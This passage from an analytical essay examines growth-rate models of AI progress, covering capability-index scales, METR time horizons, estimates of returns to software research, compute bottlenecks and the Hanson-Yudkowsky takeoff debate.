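More recent scores may be rising above the line. Epoch AI's page *Claude Opus 4.5* gives 173 as the best score so far, up 20 points in less than eleven months from the 153 of Google's November 2025 model. It is too early to be sure, because a top score can easily be off by three points and Epoch AI's estimates change a little between editions. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, has 150 in one edition and 152 in the other.

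Even if the capability index rose in a perfectly straight line, that wouldn't show that AI progress is merely steady. The model relates capability and difficulty to a benchmark score using the same S-shaped curve that turns an Elo lead into an expected score. If we replace every capability C with e^C and every difficulty D with e^D, and adjust the formula to match, it predicts exactly the same score for every AI model on every benchmark. The new index grows exponentially wherever the old one grows linearly, and no benchmark result could be evidence for one over the other.

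Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that absolute values of the Epoch Capabilities Index are meaningless by themselves. A rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but other things people care about need not increase linearly with the index. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* adds that the index has no human baseline and no score that represents human-level general intelligence. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the index to IQ, where modelling assumptions also set the intervals, so going from an IQ of 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100.

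Changes in the slope are also hard to interpret. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the index rises 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before. Compressing the higher scores would remove the bend, but a modeller would need a reason to start compressing at that point. Epoch AI notes that METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, began growing faster in the same year. The forum post suggests that a shared measurement artefact may explain both accelerations, since developers build models and benchmarks in response to each other.

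Some comparisons don't depend on the scale. In Epoch AI's table, Meta went from 133 with Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 to 153 with Muse Spark in April 2026, in twelve months. OpenAI went from 136 with o1-preview in September 2024 to 150 with GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, in almost thirteen months. OpenAI's range lies inside Meta's, so Meta improved more in less time on any scale that keeps the scores in the same order.

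If these scores are about right, no single f(G) can describe both companies, because they crossed the same levels at different speeds. This isn't surprising, since Meta came later, when better chips were on sale and other companies had already shown what worked.

### What survives a change of scale

Changing the scale of G in a way that preserves the ranking of systems does not change the date on which AI first matches a particular system. Generation times also stay the same, because they are measured in months rather than in units of G.

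Ord also shows that singular growth usually stays singular when the measure changes. He calls two measures similar if each rises without bound whenever the other does. G and log G are similar, so if G passes every finite level before some date, log G does too, and the date is the same.

The blow-up integral gives the same answer. Suppose B = h(G), where h is any smooth function that always rises. A small step in G becomes a step in B that is h′(G) times as large. The speed of B is also h′(G) times the speed of G, so the two factors cancel when we divide the step by the speed:

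dB/g(B) = dG/f(G)

Here g is the rate law for B. Both sides equal the same short interval of time, so integrating them to infinity gives the same blow-up date on either scale.

Ord describes g as a slower-growing function than f when B is log G. This is true for exponential growth, but not when f(G) = G², because g(B) is then e^B, which grows faster than any power of B. In that case, taking the logarithm makes the rate law steeper, even though it flattens the curve of progress over time.

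Growth that is faster than exponential but never singular may no longer be faster than exponential when G is measured on a different scale. If dG/dt = G log G, for instance, log G grows only exponentially. A forecaster therefore has to name the scale when warning of super-exponential growth, but often doesn't have to when warning of a singularity.

The guarantee fails when one measure can go to infinity while the other stops at a finite level. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure of how long a system runs before it makes a mistake. Suppose an AI system gets 90 percent of some type of task right, and this reliability rises by one percentage point a month. Measured in tasks, the mean time between failures is 1 divided by the failure rate.

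| Month | Reliability | Tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 5 | 95% | 20 |
| 9 | 99% | 100 |
| 9.9 | 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 10 | 100% | no finite value |

If G is the number of tasks per failure, then dG/dt = 0.01G², with time in months. This gives the same hyperbola, with p = 2, that Solomonoff and Bostrom reached. Here G actually reaches infinity in month ten, but that only means the system has stopped making mistakes on this type of task.

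Ord borrows a distinction from physics to describe this. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole had a singularity at the event horizon, the boundary from which nothing can return. Physicists took decades to establish that this singularity came only from the coordinates he used, while the one at the centre of the black hole could not be removed by changing coordinates. Infinite time between failures is a coordinate singularity in the same sense. A system could reach it and still be uncreative or slow to learn, and another system might do much harder tasks with far less computing power.

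So a singularity in some measure of AI isn't necessarily absurd or important. Ord adds that a measure of this kind seems unlikely to drive the feedback loop, since a system that goes longer without an error doesn't necessarily build the next one sooner.

### Two systems with the same G

Now suppose that everyone has agreed on a scale. G might still not determine its own speed. Let

G = H × S

where H is the amount of hardware and S is the efficiency of the software. Hold H fixed, and suppose that research effort is proportional to G but software gets harder to improve as it gets better:

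dS/dt = cG/S

Since G/S is just H, software improves at the constant speed cH. Multiplying by H gives the speed of G:

dG/dt = cH²

A system with H = 100 and S = 1 has the same G as one with H = 1 and S = 100, since both have G = 100. But the first grows at 10,000c and the second at c. If c is 0.01 per year, the first doubles its G in a year and the second takes ten thousand years. The second system has already made the easy software improvements, and it has only a hundredth of the hardware to run any new ones.

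This isn't an exotic example. It is the economists' equation for software research with λ = 1 and β = 2, where λ is again the effect of adding researchers and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. For other values, the same steps give

dG/dt = cH^β G^(1+λ−β)

When two systems have the same G but one has a hundred times as much hardware, their speeds differ by a factor of 100^β. The factor is 10,000 if β is 2, 10 if β is 0.5, and 1 if β is zero. The older models assumed that ideas never get harder to find, so they lost nothing by merging hardware and software into one number. If ideas do get harder to find, a system's speed also depends on how much of its G comes from hardware and how much from software.

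An equation in G alone is exact in two situations. In the first, H and S affect the speed only through G, as they do when β is zero. In the second, H and S keep a fixed relation to each other, so G determines both. Each system above meets the second condition on its own, because its H never changes. Each therefore has an exact single-variable law with a constant speed, but the two speeds differ by a factor of 10,000.

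The relation between the parts can also decide the shape of the curve. Keep the equation for software, but let hardware grow with it:

- If H stays fixed, G grows linearly.
- If H always equals S, then dG/dt = 2cG, and G grows exponentially.
- If H always equals S², then dG/dt = 3cG^(4/3), and G reaches infinity in finite time.

These cases differ only in how much hardware people buy as the software improves, so a law fitted to G will hold only as long as they keep buying in the same way. Suppose that H has always equalled S, both have reached 10, and an export ban then freezes H. The speed of G immediately falls from 200c to 100c and stays there, so G switches from exponential to linear growth, which nobody could have predicted from its past values.

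### Does intelligence have a unit?

Philosophers have argued about the same difficulty by asking what it means for intelligence to grow. Thorstad distinguishes absolute growth, where going from 1 to 2 counts the same as going from 2 to 3, from relative growth, where it counts the same as going from 2 to 4. Doubling times and the exponent p describe relative growth, which only makes sense on a scale with a true zero. Celsius doesn't have one, so 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10. Physicists could replace it with a scale that does because the laws of heat imply an absolute zero. IQ, Elo and Epoch's index have no such zero. Adding 1,000 to every Elo rating, for example, wouldn't change any player's predicted chance of winning.

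Comparing distances between levels of intelligence is also ambiguous, because a distance can be measured as a difference or a ratio. Chalmers imagines a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. If the mouse scores 1, the human 100 and the machine 1,000, the machine meets this standard when we subtract scores, since its lead of 900 exceeds the human's lead of 99. It falls well short when we divide them, because it has only ten times the human's score, while the human has a hundred times the mouse's.

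The proportionality thesis, that design ability rises in proportion to intelligence, can also be made true or false by changing the scale. The machines whose gains halved each time have intelligence levels of 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, never passing 2, so the thesis is false on that scale. Relabeling each level x as 2/(2 − x) gives the same machines levels of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, without limit. Every machine is then twice as intelligent as its designer, and the thesis is true. The thesis is therefore meaningful only if the scale is chosen on independent grounds.

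In *The Singularity* (2010), Chalmers supported the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggested that a fairly small difference in their capacities made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad objects that this argument switches between intelligence and the ability to design. He thinks many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent systems. If the argument is about design ability throughout, it isn't clear that Turing's computers had any design ability, or that the gap between Turing and the average person was small. As in the hardware and software problem, G combines two separate things, here intelligence and design skill.

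The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, objected that intelligence is hard to define and even harder to measure. Chalmers's answer to this objection is that his argument doesn't need general intelligence, only some capacity that amplifies itself and correlates with other capacities that matter. This is a good answer to anyone who doubts that general intelligence exists, but it depends heavily on the correlation holding far above the levels at which anyone has observed it. The system that stopped making mistakes shows how one measure can rise sharply while everything else lags behind. Hutter (2012), in *Can intelligence explode?*, thought that Chalmers still hadn't addressed what it could mean for intelligence to explode.

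The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad argues, reasonably, that anyone who claims such a large increase must explain what kind of intelligence they mean and why more of it should bring proportionally more ability to design machines. He suggests one candidate, the AI researcher François Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. People can count the inputs to learning, such as examples or hours of practice, but someone still has to decide how to weigh one skill against another.

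Forethought measures gains in ability by converting them into equivalent gains in headcount. Headcount has a real zero, so what counts as twice as much doesn't depend on a choice of scale. The method works as long as extra workers can substitute for better ones. But if no number of chess beginners voting on each move could play like a grandmaster, the grandmaster's ability can't be converted into a number of beginners.

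The most robust reply is to measure progress in time instead of units of intelligence. If AI does in one year what people alone would have done in ten, that is true on every scale of intelligence, because the claim only compares the dates on which the same systems appear. This comparison still requires an estimate of how fast people would have progressed by themselves. It also cannot be made for levels that people alone would never have reached, because there is no second date.

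## Whether data can reveal the growth law

If everyone agreed on a scale and G does determine its own speed, a long enough record of G would show which rate law it follows. The closer p is to 1, the longer the record must be, and many of the disputed values are close to 1.

At p = 1.1, each doubling takes 7 percent less time than the one before. If each measurement of G is typically off by 20 percent, the measured length of a single doubling is typically off by more than a third, so nobody could detect a 7 percent change by timing two doublings in a row.

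A longer record helps because small departures from exponential growth add up. Over five doublings (a 32-fold increase in G), a curve with p = 1.1 never differs by more than 16 percent from an exponential with the same endpoints. Over ten doublings, the largest gap is a factor of 1.8, which a careful observer would notice. But by then half of the time from the start of the record to the singularity has passed, and the test works only if G obeyed the same law throughout.

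### Population and world output

The longest records describe people rather than machines. In *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*, published in *Science* in 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot took world population as G and fitted a curve to estimates covering about two thousand years. Their formula was

G = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

with t as the calendar year. This is a hyperbola with p almost exactly 2, and it reaches infinity on the date in the title. The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates, in billions of people.

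| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

Sandberg dates the failure of such fits to about 1970, and the growth rates support that date. The formula needs population growth of 1.7 percent a year in 1970, 2.7 percent in 1990 and 5.9 percent in 2010, while actual growth peaked at a little over 2 percent in the 1960s and then fell. But population had been higher than the formula predicted, so the slowdown brought the two closer together until the mid-1990s, and someone who checked only the totals would have seen the fit improve for twenty-five years after the law had stopped working.

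Michael Kremer's 1993 model helps explain both the long success and the failure. In the model, more people improve technology, and better technology supports more people. Output per person stays at subsistence level, so better technology never makes anyone richer, and p is 2. Kremer found that such growth roughly matched the historical record.

He also compared several separate histories, which a single curve can't provide. When the ice age ended, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and small Flinders Island from Eurasia and from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the regions that began with more people should have advanced further by 1500, and their technology did rank in that order. This is good evidence that population matters for technology, but it can't determine the exponent, because there are only five regions and they also differ in climate, crops and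 animals.

The second half of the loop broke because people had fewer children as they became richer, so better technology no longer led to proportionally more people. No one could have predicted this from the equation for G, because it has no term for how many children people choose to have. Sandberg describes two later attempts to repair the model. Sergei Kapitza kept growth driven by the square of population but limited how fast humans can reproduce, which removes the singularity much as a minimum generation length does. Francis Heylighen suggested that families had moved from having many children to investing more in each, so technology could keep accelerating even as population growth slowed.

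World output is a natural replacement for population as G. The economist Robin Hanson fitted curves to estimates of it over the last two million years. Sandberg reports that a hyperbola fit them less well than a few exponential growth modes joined together, with doubling times of 224,000 years for hunting, 909 years for farming and 6.3 years for industry. Hanson's curve also allows enormous acceleration, since each mode is more than a hundred times as fast as the last. But the growth rate is constant within a mode, so it can't be used to predict when the next one will begin.

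David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) fitted the rate law to gross world product since 10,000 BCE. He added random shocks to the law, so that an unusually good century also raises the starting point for the next one, and estimated the parameter values that made the whole record most likely. In the fitted model, growth is faster than exponential, and the median date for infinite output is 2047. The model also implies that growth in recent decades should have been faster than it was.

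Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) objects to this whole family of fits. Estimates of output in the distant past are little better than guesses, and without them the record looks as much like a single jump, the Industrial Revolution, as like a smooth hyperbola. The objection seems right, because most of the bend in a curve fitted to ten thousand years of data comes from the last few centuries, and the early points that would distinguish a hyperbola from a series of jumps are the least reliable.

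### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has produced the most widely used record of AI progress. METR times skilled people on a set of software and research tasks, then has AI systems attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve of each system's success rate against the time people needed. The task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent is the system's time horizon, which serves as G.

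METR's January 2026 table gives the horizon's doubling time as 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) quotes 95 percent intervals of 162 to 223 days for the first figure and 107 to 161 days for the second. The two intervals don't quite overlap, which is decent evidence that the horizon has grown faster in recent years, though not for any particular rate law. Hyperbolic growth would shorten the doubling time like this, but so would exponential growth that sped up once, perhaps when the first reasoning models appeared in 2024.

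Whether progress appears to be accelerating can depend on a few measurements. GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 60 minutes in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later. The horizon doubled every 174 days between the first two models and every 113 days between the last two, a clear acceleration. If the figure for Opus 4.5 were 160 minutes instead, the second doubling time would be 193 days, and progress would have slowed slightly.

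An error of that size is possible. METR's first estimate for Opus 4.5, in December 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. All systems share part of this error because they attempt the same tasks, so the ratio between two horizons is better known than either horizon. Even so, in March 2026 METR corrected its method and lowered recent horizons by up to 20 percent, much more than the 7 percent per doubling that separates p = 1.1 from an exponential.

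The measurements are also reaching their upper limit. In March 2026, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, but it considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Other estimates from 2026 put the doubling time at around four months, which is longer than METR's 89 days. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives 4 to 4.5 months. These longer doubling times don't refute acceleration, since the estimates cover different periods and success rates, but they are the opposite of what we would expect if doublings keep getting shorter.

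Tadepalli uses an estimate that better algorithms account for 46 percent of the horizon's growth and more training compute for the rest. On that estimate, more than half of the growth depends on how fast companies buy chips. If they bought chips faster in 2024 than in 2021, the horizon's growth would have accelerated even without any feedback from AI to AI research.

### Doublings that shrink by a tenth

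The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI progress, in April 2025. One variant in the accompanying timelines forecast extrapolated METR's horizon on the assumption that each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes time T, all the doublings together take

T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + ...) = 10T

so the horizon becomes infinite after ten first-doubling times. The starting horizon doesn't appear in this sum. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the singularity comes in 45 months for any system whatever.

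The table shows how long the horizon then takes to reach 2,000 hours, about a working year, from three starting points. Only the first is similar to the horizon of a real AI system.

| Starting horizon | Each doubling 10% shorter | Every doubling 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 31 months | 49 months |
| 1 second | 41 months | 103 months |
| 1 nanosecond | 45 months | 237 months |

Under the forecast, a system that can do a nanosecond of human work reaches a working year's worth only fourteen months after one that can do an hour. This absurd result comes from setting the first doubling time separately from the horizon, not from hyperbolic growth itself. If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last, p = 1.15, and under a fixed rate law with that exponent a system with a much lower horizon would also have a much longer doubling time. Once a forecaster has chosen T and the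 10 percent, the measured horizon has little effect on the forecast.

The pseudonymous writer titotal made this insensitivity central to a long critique in June 2025. He also argued that the forecast's accelerating curve had little empirical support and matched METR's past data poorly. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model, but defended the idea that each doubling takes less time than the last. If AI becomes able to do any task a person can do, however long, its measured horizon must go to infinity by some date, so its doublings must eventually get shorter.

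Lifland's argument is sound, but it implies that the singularity comes from how the horizon is measured, just as the time between failures becomes infinite for a system that stops making mistakes. The argument justifies expecting some acceleration before AI matches people at long tasks. It doesn't establish whether the acceleration has started, why it should be 10 percent per doubling, or what happens to AI progress after the horizon becomes infinite.

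The group's later *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) represents coding, experiments and the judgement to choose good experiments separately, so it no longer relies on one curve in the same way. It uses the horizon mainly to estimate when AI can take over the coding. Successive doublings of the horizon can still get easier. How much easier remains a matter of judgement, but readers can see which part of the forecast it affects.

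### Estimating the returns to software research

Researchers can study the rate law before growth accelerates. The returns parameter r is the number of times software efficiency (G here) doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Under full automation, growth explodes only if r is above 1. While people still do most of the research, anyone with records of efficiency and effort can estimate r. If both have grown steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort.

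Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, applied more careful statistical methods to five fields of software. They warn that dividing growth rates probably overstates the returns for computer chess by a lot. They also note that effort may respond to progress as well as cause it, since a field that is doing well attracts researchers, and that they cannot correct for this with their chess data. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, added more estimates, including one for language models.

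| Field | Central estimate of r | Interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Computer vision | 1.3 | 0.7 to 2.1 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 | Ho and Whitfill |
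| Solvers for logic puzzles | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 | Erdil and colleagues |

All the intervals are 90 percent intervals except the one for chess, which is a 95 percent interval that Tadepalli calculated from the published standard error. Five of the seven include the threshold of 1. Chess has the best data and the lowest central estimate, but language models are closer to what an intelligence explosion would involve, and their interval lies just above 1.

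Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use these estimates to calculate how quickly progress would accelerate. They average Ho and Whitfill's results across three fields and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, where λ measures the effect of adding researchers and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With these values, each doubling of efficiency takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months.

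This λ is surprisingly high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of research, whereas economists usually put λ below 1. Here r, the ratio λ/β, is about 1.39. If we keep r and the first doubling time the same but set λ to 1, the tenfold acceleration takes 23 months. If λ is 0.5, it takes 44 months, and efficiency must first rise about 15-millionfold, compared with less than 400-fold in the original case. Data that determine the ratio of λ to β can therefore still leave the speed of an explosion very uncertain.

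### From a measured r to the r that matters

An automated laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would also operate under different conditions from past research. In its March 2025 paper on whether automation would cause a software explosion, Forethought estimated r at about 1 to 4, then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 to account for fixed compute.

A few months later, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) started from the vision estimate of 1.4 and showed each correction it applied.

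| Correction | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also allows more capable systems | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after the main training run | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No new, larger scales of hardware on which to find easy improvements | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The final range is 0.4 to 3.6. The first correction, a doubling, rests on small machine-learning experiments that suggest a factor of about 1.7 and studies of human productivity that suggest about 2.5. Without it, the final figure would be 0.6, and growth would fizzle. The correction is reasonable, since better AI researchers contribute more than extra copies of the old ones. But it converts ability into headcount, and whether the estimate implies an explosion or a fizzle depends on the conversion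 factor.

With Forethought's median values, p is only about 1.05. At first, each doubling takes 3.4 percent less time than the last, which is half the reduction at p = 1.1, and that was already hard to detect. The model also lowers r with every doubling as software nears its ceiling. In the median case, r falls below 1 after about seven doublings, and by then the doubling time has shrunk by roughly 12 percent. Most of the speed in this case comes from a jump in k, because the model separately assumes that full automation immediately makes software progress eight times as fast.

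Forethought's simulations cover a wide spread of values around the median. Forethought estimates about a 60 percent chance that software progress alone compresses more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it compresses more than ten. It calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and has little confidence in the specific numbers.

Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, splits G into two quantities, capability and efficiency, instead of converting one into the other. Capability is the share of research tasks AI can do, and efficiency is how much work a unit of compute does on those tasks. Both have to improve fast enough. If capability lags, the tasks that only people can do limit overall progress. If efficiency lags, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks.

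To measure capability, Tadepalli combines METR's time horizon with the spread of task lengths. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer, and that the proportion of work in long tasks falls off as a power of their length. Each doubling of the horizon then automates about 60 percent of the remaining human-only work. The resulting capability returns are 3.45, with a 95 percent interval of 0.60 to 8.22. For efficiency, he divides a growth rate of 0.92 a year by a growth rate of 0.86 in research staff, which gives 1.07, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52. (Both rates are continuous ones.)

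That 1.07 is only just above the threshold. With his central figure for efficiency, the result is 1.44 at the low end of his range for staff growth (0.64) and 0.80 at the high end (1.15). In his simulations, both returns exceed 1 in 49 percent of draws. He says this isn't the probability of an explosion, since it only reflects the ranges he put in. The rate of efficiency progress matters most. An explosion occurs in none of the draws from the slowest fifth of that rate and in 85 percent of those from the fastest fifth.

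Chan and colleagues list further reasons why measured values of r could be wrong in either direction. Research staff and computing power grew together, so some of the progress credited to people may have come from chips. In the other direction, most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run. Ho and Whitfill count the people who publish papers in a field, so the growth rate they get depends on where they draw the field's boundary. Economists have tested these models on economies and industries that grow by a few percent a year, far more slowly than an intelligence explosion would.

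### Whether researchers can do without more chips

The largest dispute is over how far extra AI researchers can compensate for a shortage of compute for experiments. Economists express this through the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a lack of another. If the elasticity is zero, a million extra AI researchers achieve nothing without more chips to test their ideas on, but if it is high, they can make up for the missing chips by thinking harder.

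Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour using data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model, the two are strong substitutes, so a software explosion could go ahead on fixed hardware. Their alternative model, which accounts for frontier experiments needing more compute as AI systems grow, gives an elasticity close to zero from the same data.

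The data can't settle which model is right, because the answer depends on how large an experiment must be to give useful results. Forethought is hopeful about small experiments, noting that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But those predictions extended a known method to a larger scale, which is easier than finding out whether a new method will keep working there. Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* raises the possibility that much of the measured gain in efficiency came from a few innovations that help more at larger scales. If so, part of the apparent return to research effort came from building bigger computers, and r would be lower once the computers stopped growing.

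Forethought's simulations set the elasticity at exactly 1, between the two results. At that value, AI researchers can partly make up for missing chips, with diminishing success. This is a sensible compromise, but no measurement supports that exact value.

### Signs of acceleration in 2026

If AI already speeds up AI research, direct measurements might show it before a long-run growth curve does. Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. The share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent to 26 percent between March and August 2026. The drawback of using this share as G is that it can't exceed 100 percent, so its curve would flatten even if AI took over research completely.

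Tadepalli's equations give an upper limit on how much research capacity could grow if AI did 26 percent of the work and its labour on those tasks were unlimited. The limit is a factor of 1.35 if progress on one kind of task can't make up at all for a lack of progress on another, and about 2.2 under Tadepalli's central assumption about how far tasks can replace one another. The real gain should be smaller, because compute is limited and people still supervise the work.

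Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at AI doubling the pace of progress, so that one year brings about as much as two years used to. Reaching it would be important but wouldn't identify the growth law, because automation could double the pace once by raising k and still leave the exponent p below 1. Under a power law with constant k and p above 1, the growth rate doubles after 1/(p − 1) doublings of G. That is about 2.6 doublings with the average estimates that Chan and colleagues use, and 20 with Forethought's median values. The time between a twofold and a fourfold speed-up would therefore be more informative than the date of the twofold one.

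*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, asks whether AI can keep accelerating its own capabilities (G in this analysis) without more people or chips from outside. According to Chan and colleagues' summary, productivity gains from AI haven't reached the level this requires, but gains from newer systems are probably getting close. To estimate the gap properly, researchers would need to know how companies divide their spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems as researchers, but companies publish little of this information.

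Other evidence is less impressive. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. In his case, G is success on those tasks. Chan and colleagues, who are more worried about an explosion, also note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. These results are compatible with Anthropic's figures, because AI can take over a growing share of routine work while still failing at the hardest tasks. If other tasks can't easily substitute for those few hard ones, the hard ones would limit the speed of research.

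Ho and Whitfill argue that settling the dispute requires experiments, and they are probably right. More years of the same kind of data won't separate the effect of researchers from that of chips if companies keep adding both at the same time. An experiment could give comparable teams the same software but different amounts of compute, or the same compute but different numbers of AI researchers, and compare how much each team improves the software. Only the large AI companies have the chips and staff to do this at full scale.

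## What the models are useful for

Until a laboratory runs such experiments, nobody can say whether p is above or below 1 for automated AI research, so any forecast that depends on p relies on a guess. The equation can still help people identify what they disagree about. Someone who predicts an AI "takeoff" may mean that growth will be fast (the speed k), that it will keep accelerating (the exponent p), that it will start suddenly (the crossover from human to machine research) or that it will go very far (the ceiling K). A modeller has to choose each of these separately, and changing one at a time shows how much a conclusion depends on it.

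### Four positions in one equation

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued in blog posts about whether an AI system could improve itself very quickly, or "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano later became the leading gradualist, with a 2018 post that revisited some of Hanson's arguments and added new ones.

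Martin and Eth (2021), in *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, compare these three with an unnamed sceptic. Of the four, only Yudkowsky and Christiano expect an intelligence explosion, and only Yudkowsky also expects a sudden jump in capability that doesn't come from self-improvement. The comparison gives no exponents, so the numbers below are illustrative, chosen to fit it. Martin and Eth also measure takeoff speed by the growth of the world economy, whereas here G stands for both the economy and AI capability.

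| Position | Exponent p | First doubling after the crossover | Crossover | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 2 | 1 week | sudden, with a jump in G | 2 weeks |
| Christiano | 1.5 | 1 year | gradual | 3.3 years |
| Hanson | 1 | 1 month | gradual | 10 months |
| Sceptic | 0.5 | 2 years | gradual, if it comes | 150 years |

Hanson denies there will be an explosion, yet his G grows a thousandfold in about a quarter of the time Christiano's takes. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, says that "fast continuous takeoff" usually means super-exponential or hyperbolic growth. Of the two, only Christiano's takeoff is fast by that definition. His curve overtakes Hanson's only about 73 seconds before the singularity in his model. By then both have grown about two-trillionfold, so the overtaking matters only if G can rise that far.

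Christiano expects AI efficiency to double about once a year while people do the research and about every six months once AI does most of it, with roughly hyperbolic growth after that. If the first doubling takes six months and p is still 1.5, a thousandfold rise takes 20 months, which is still twice Hanson's figure.

In Yudkowsky's row, lowering p from 2 to 1 lengthens the thousandfold rise from two weeks to ten weeks. Keeping p at 2 but starting with a doubling time of a year lengthens it to two years. Over this range, the speed at the crossover affects the time much more than the exponent does, although the exponent determines whether the growth is singular in the mathematical sense.

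The equation can't represent one of the disagreements. Yudkowsky expects one or a few systems to hold most of the capability, while the other three expect many comparable systems. G has the same value whether it describes one system or the total of a thousand, so the equation can't show who would control the result.

The equation can also expose a gap in a verbal argument. Martin and Eth give three conditions for a software explosion: improvements must not become "strongly" harder to find, there must be no limit just above the human level, and the pace must depend on earlier gains in intelligence rather than on physical processes that nobody can speed up. By "strongly" they mean exponentially or faster. But growth after the crossover is only linear even if recalcitrance rises in proportion to G, which is far slower than exponentially. The first condition should compare the rise in difficulty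 with the rise in effort.

### Fizzle or blow up

In *Hard Takeoff*, a post from the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky argued from the form of the equation that a process feeding its own growth should either peter out quickly or go "FOOM". He thought gradual growth was unlikely because it would need "an exactly right law of diminishing returns" to get through what he called the soft takeoff keyhole.

Doubling times in the power law stay constant over unlimited growth only if the exponent p is exactly 1. But nobody expects G to grow without limit, and over a finite range, values of p close to 1 also keep doubling times nearly constant.

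When G grows by a factor of N, its doubling time changes by a factor of N^(1−p). Over a thousandfold rise, the doubling time only doubles if p = 0.9 and only halves if p = 1.1. If the first doubling takes a year, the whole rise takes 13.9 years at p = 0.9 and 7.4 years at p = 1.1, compared with 10 years for exponential growth. Over this range, neither value of p produces a fizzle or a sudden explosion.

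The table shows how wide a range of parameter values produces gradual growth, if "gradual" means that the doubling time changes by no more than a factor of two.

| Total rise in G | Values of p that give gradual growth |
|---|---|
| tenfold | 0.70 to 1.30 |
| thousandfold | 0.90 to 1.10 |
| millionfold | 0.95 to 1.05 |
| trillionfold | 0.975 to 1.025 |
| unlimited | exactly 1 |

Whether p is likely to fall in one of these ranges depends on evidence about research. If every value from 0 to 2 were equally likely, the chance of gradual growth over a thousandfold rise would be one in ten. Forethought's median of about 1.05 is inside the range for gradual growth, but the average estimates that Chan and colleagues use imply a p of about 1.4, which is well outside it. Yudkowsky may be right that gradual growth is unlikely, but that doesn't follow from the idea of feedback alone.

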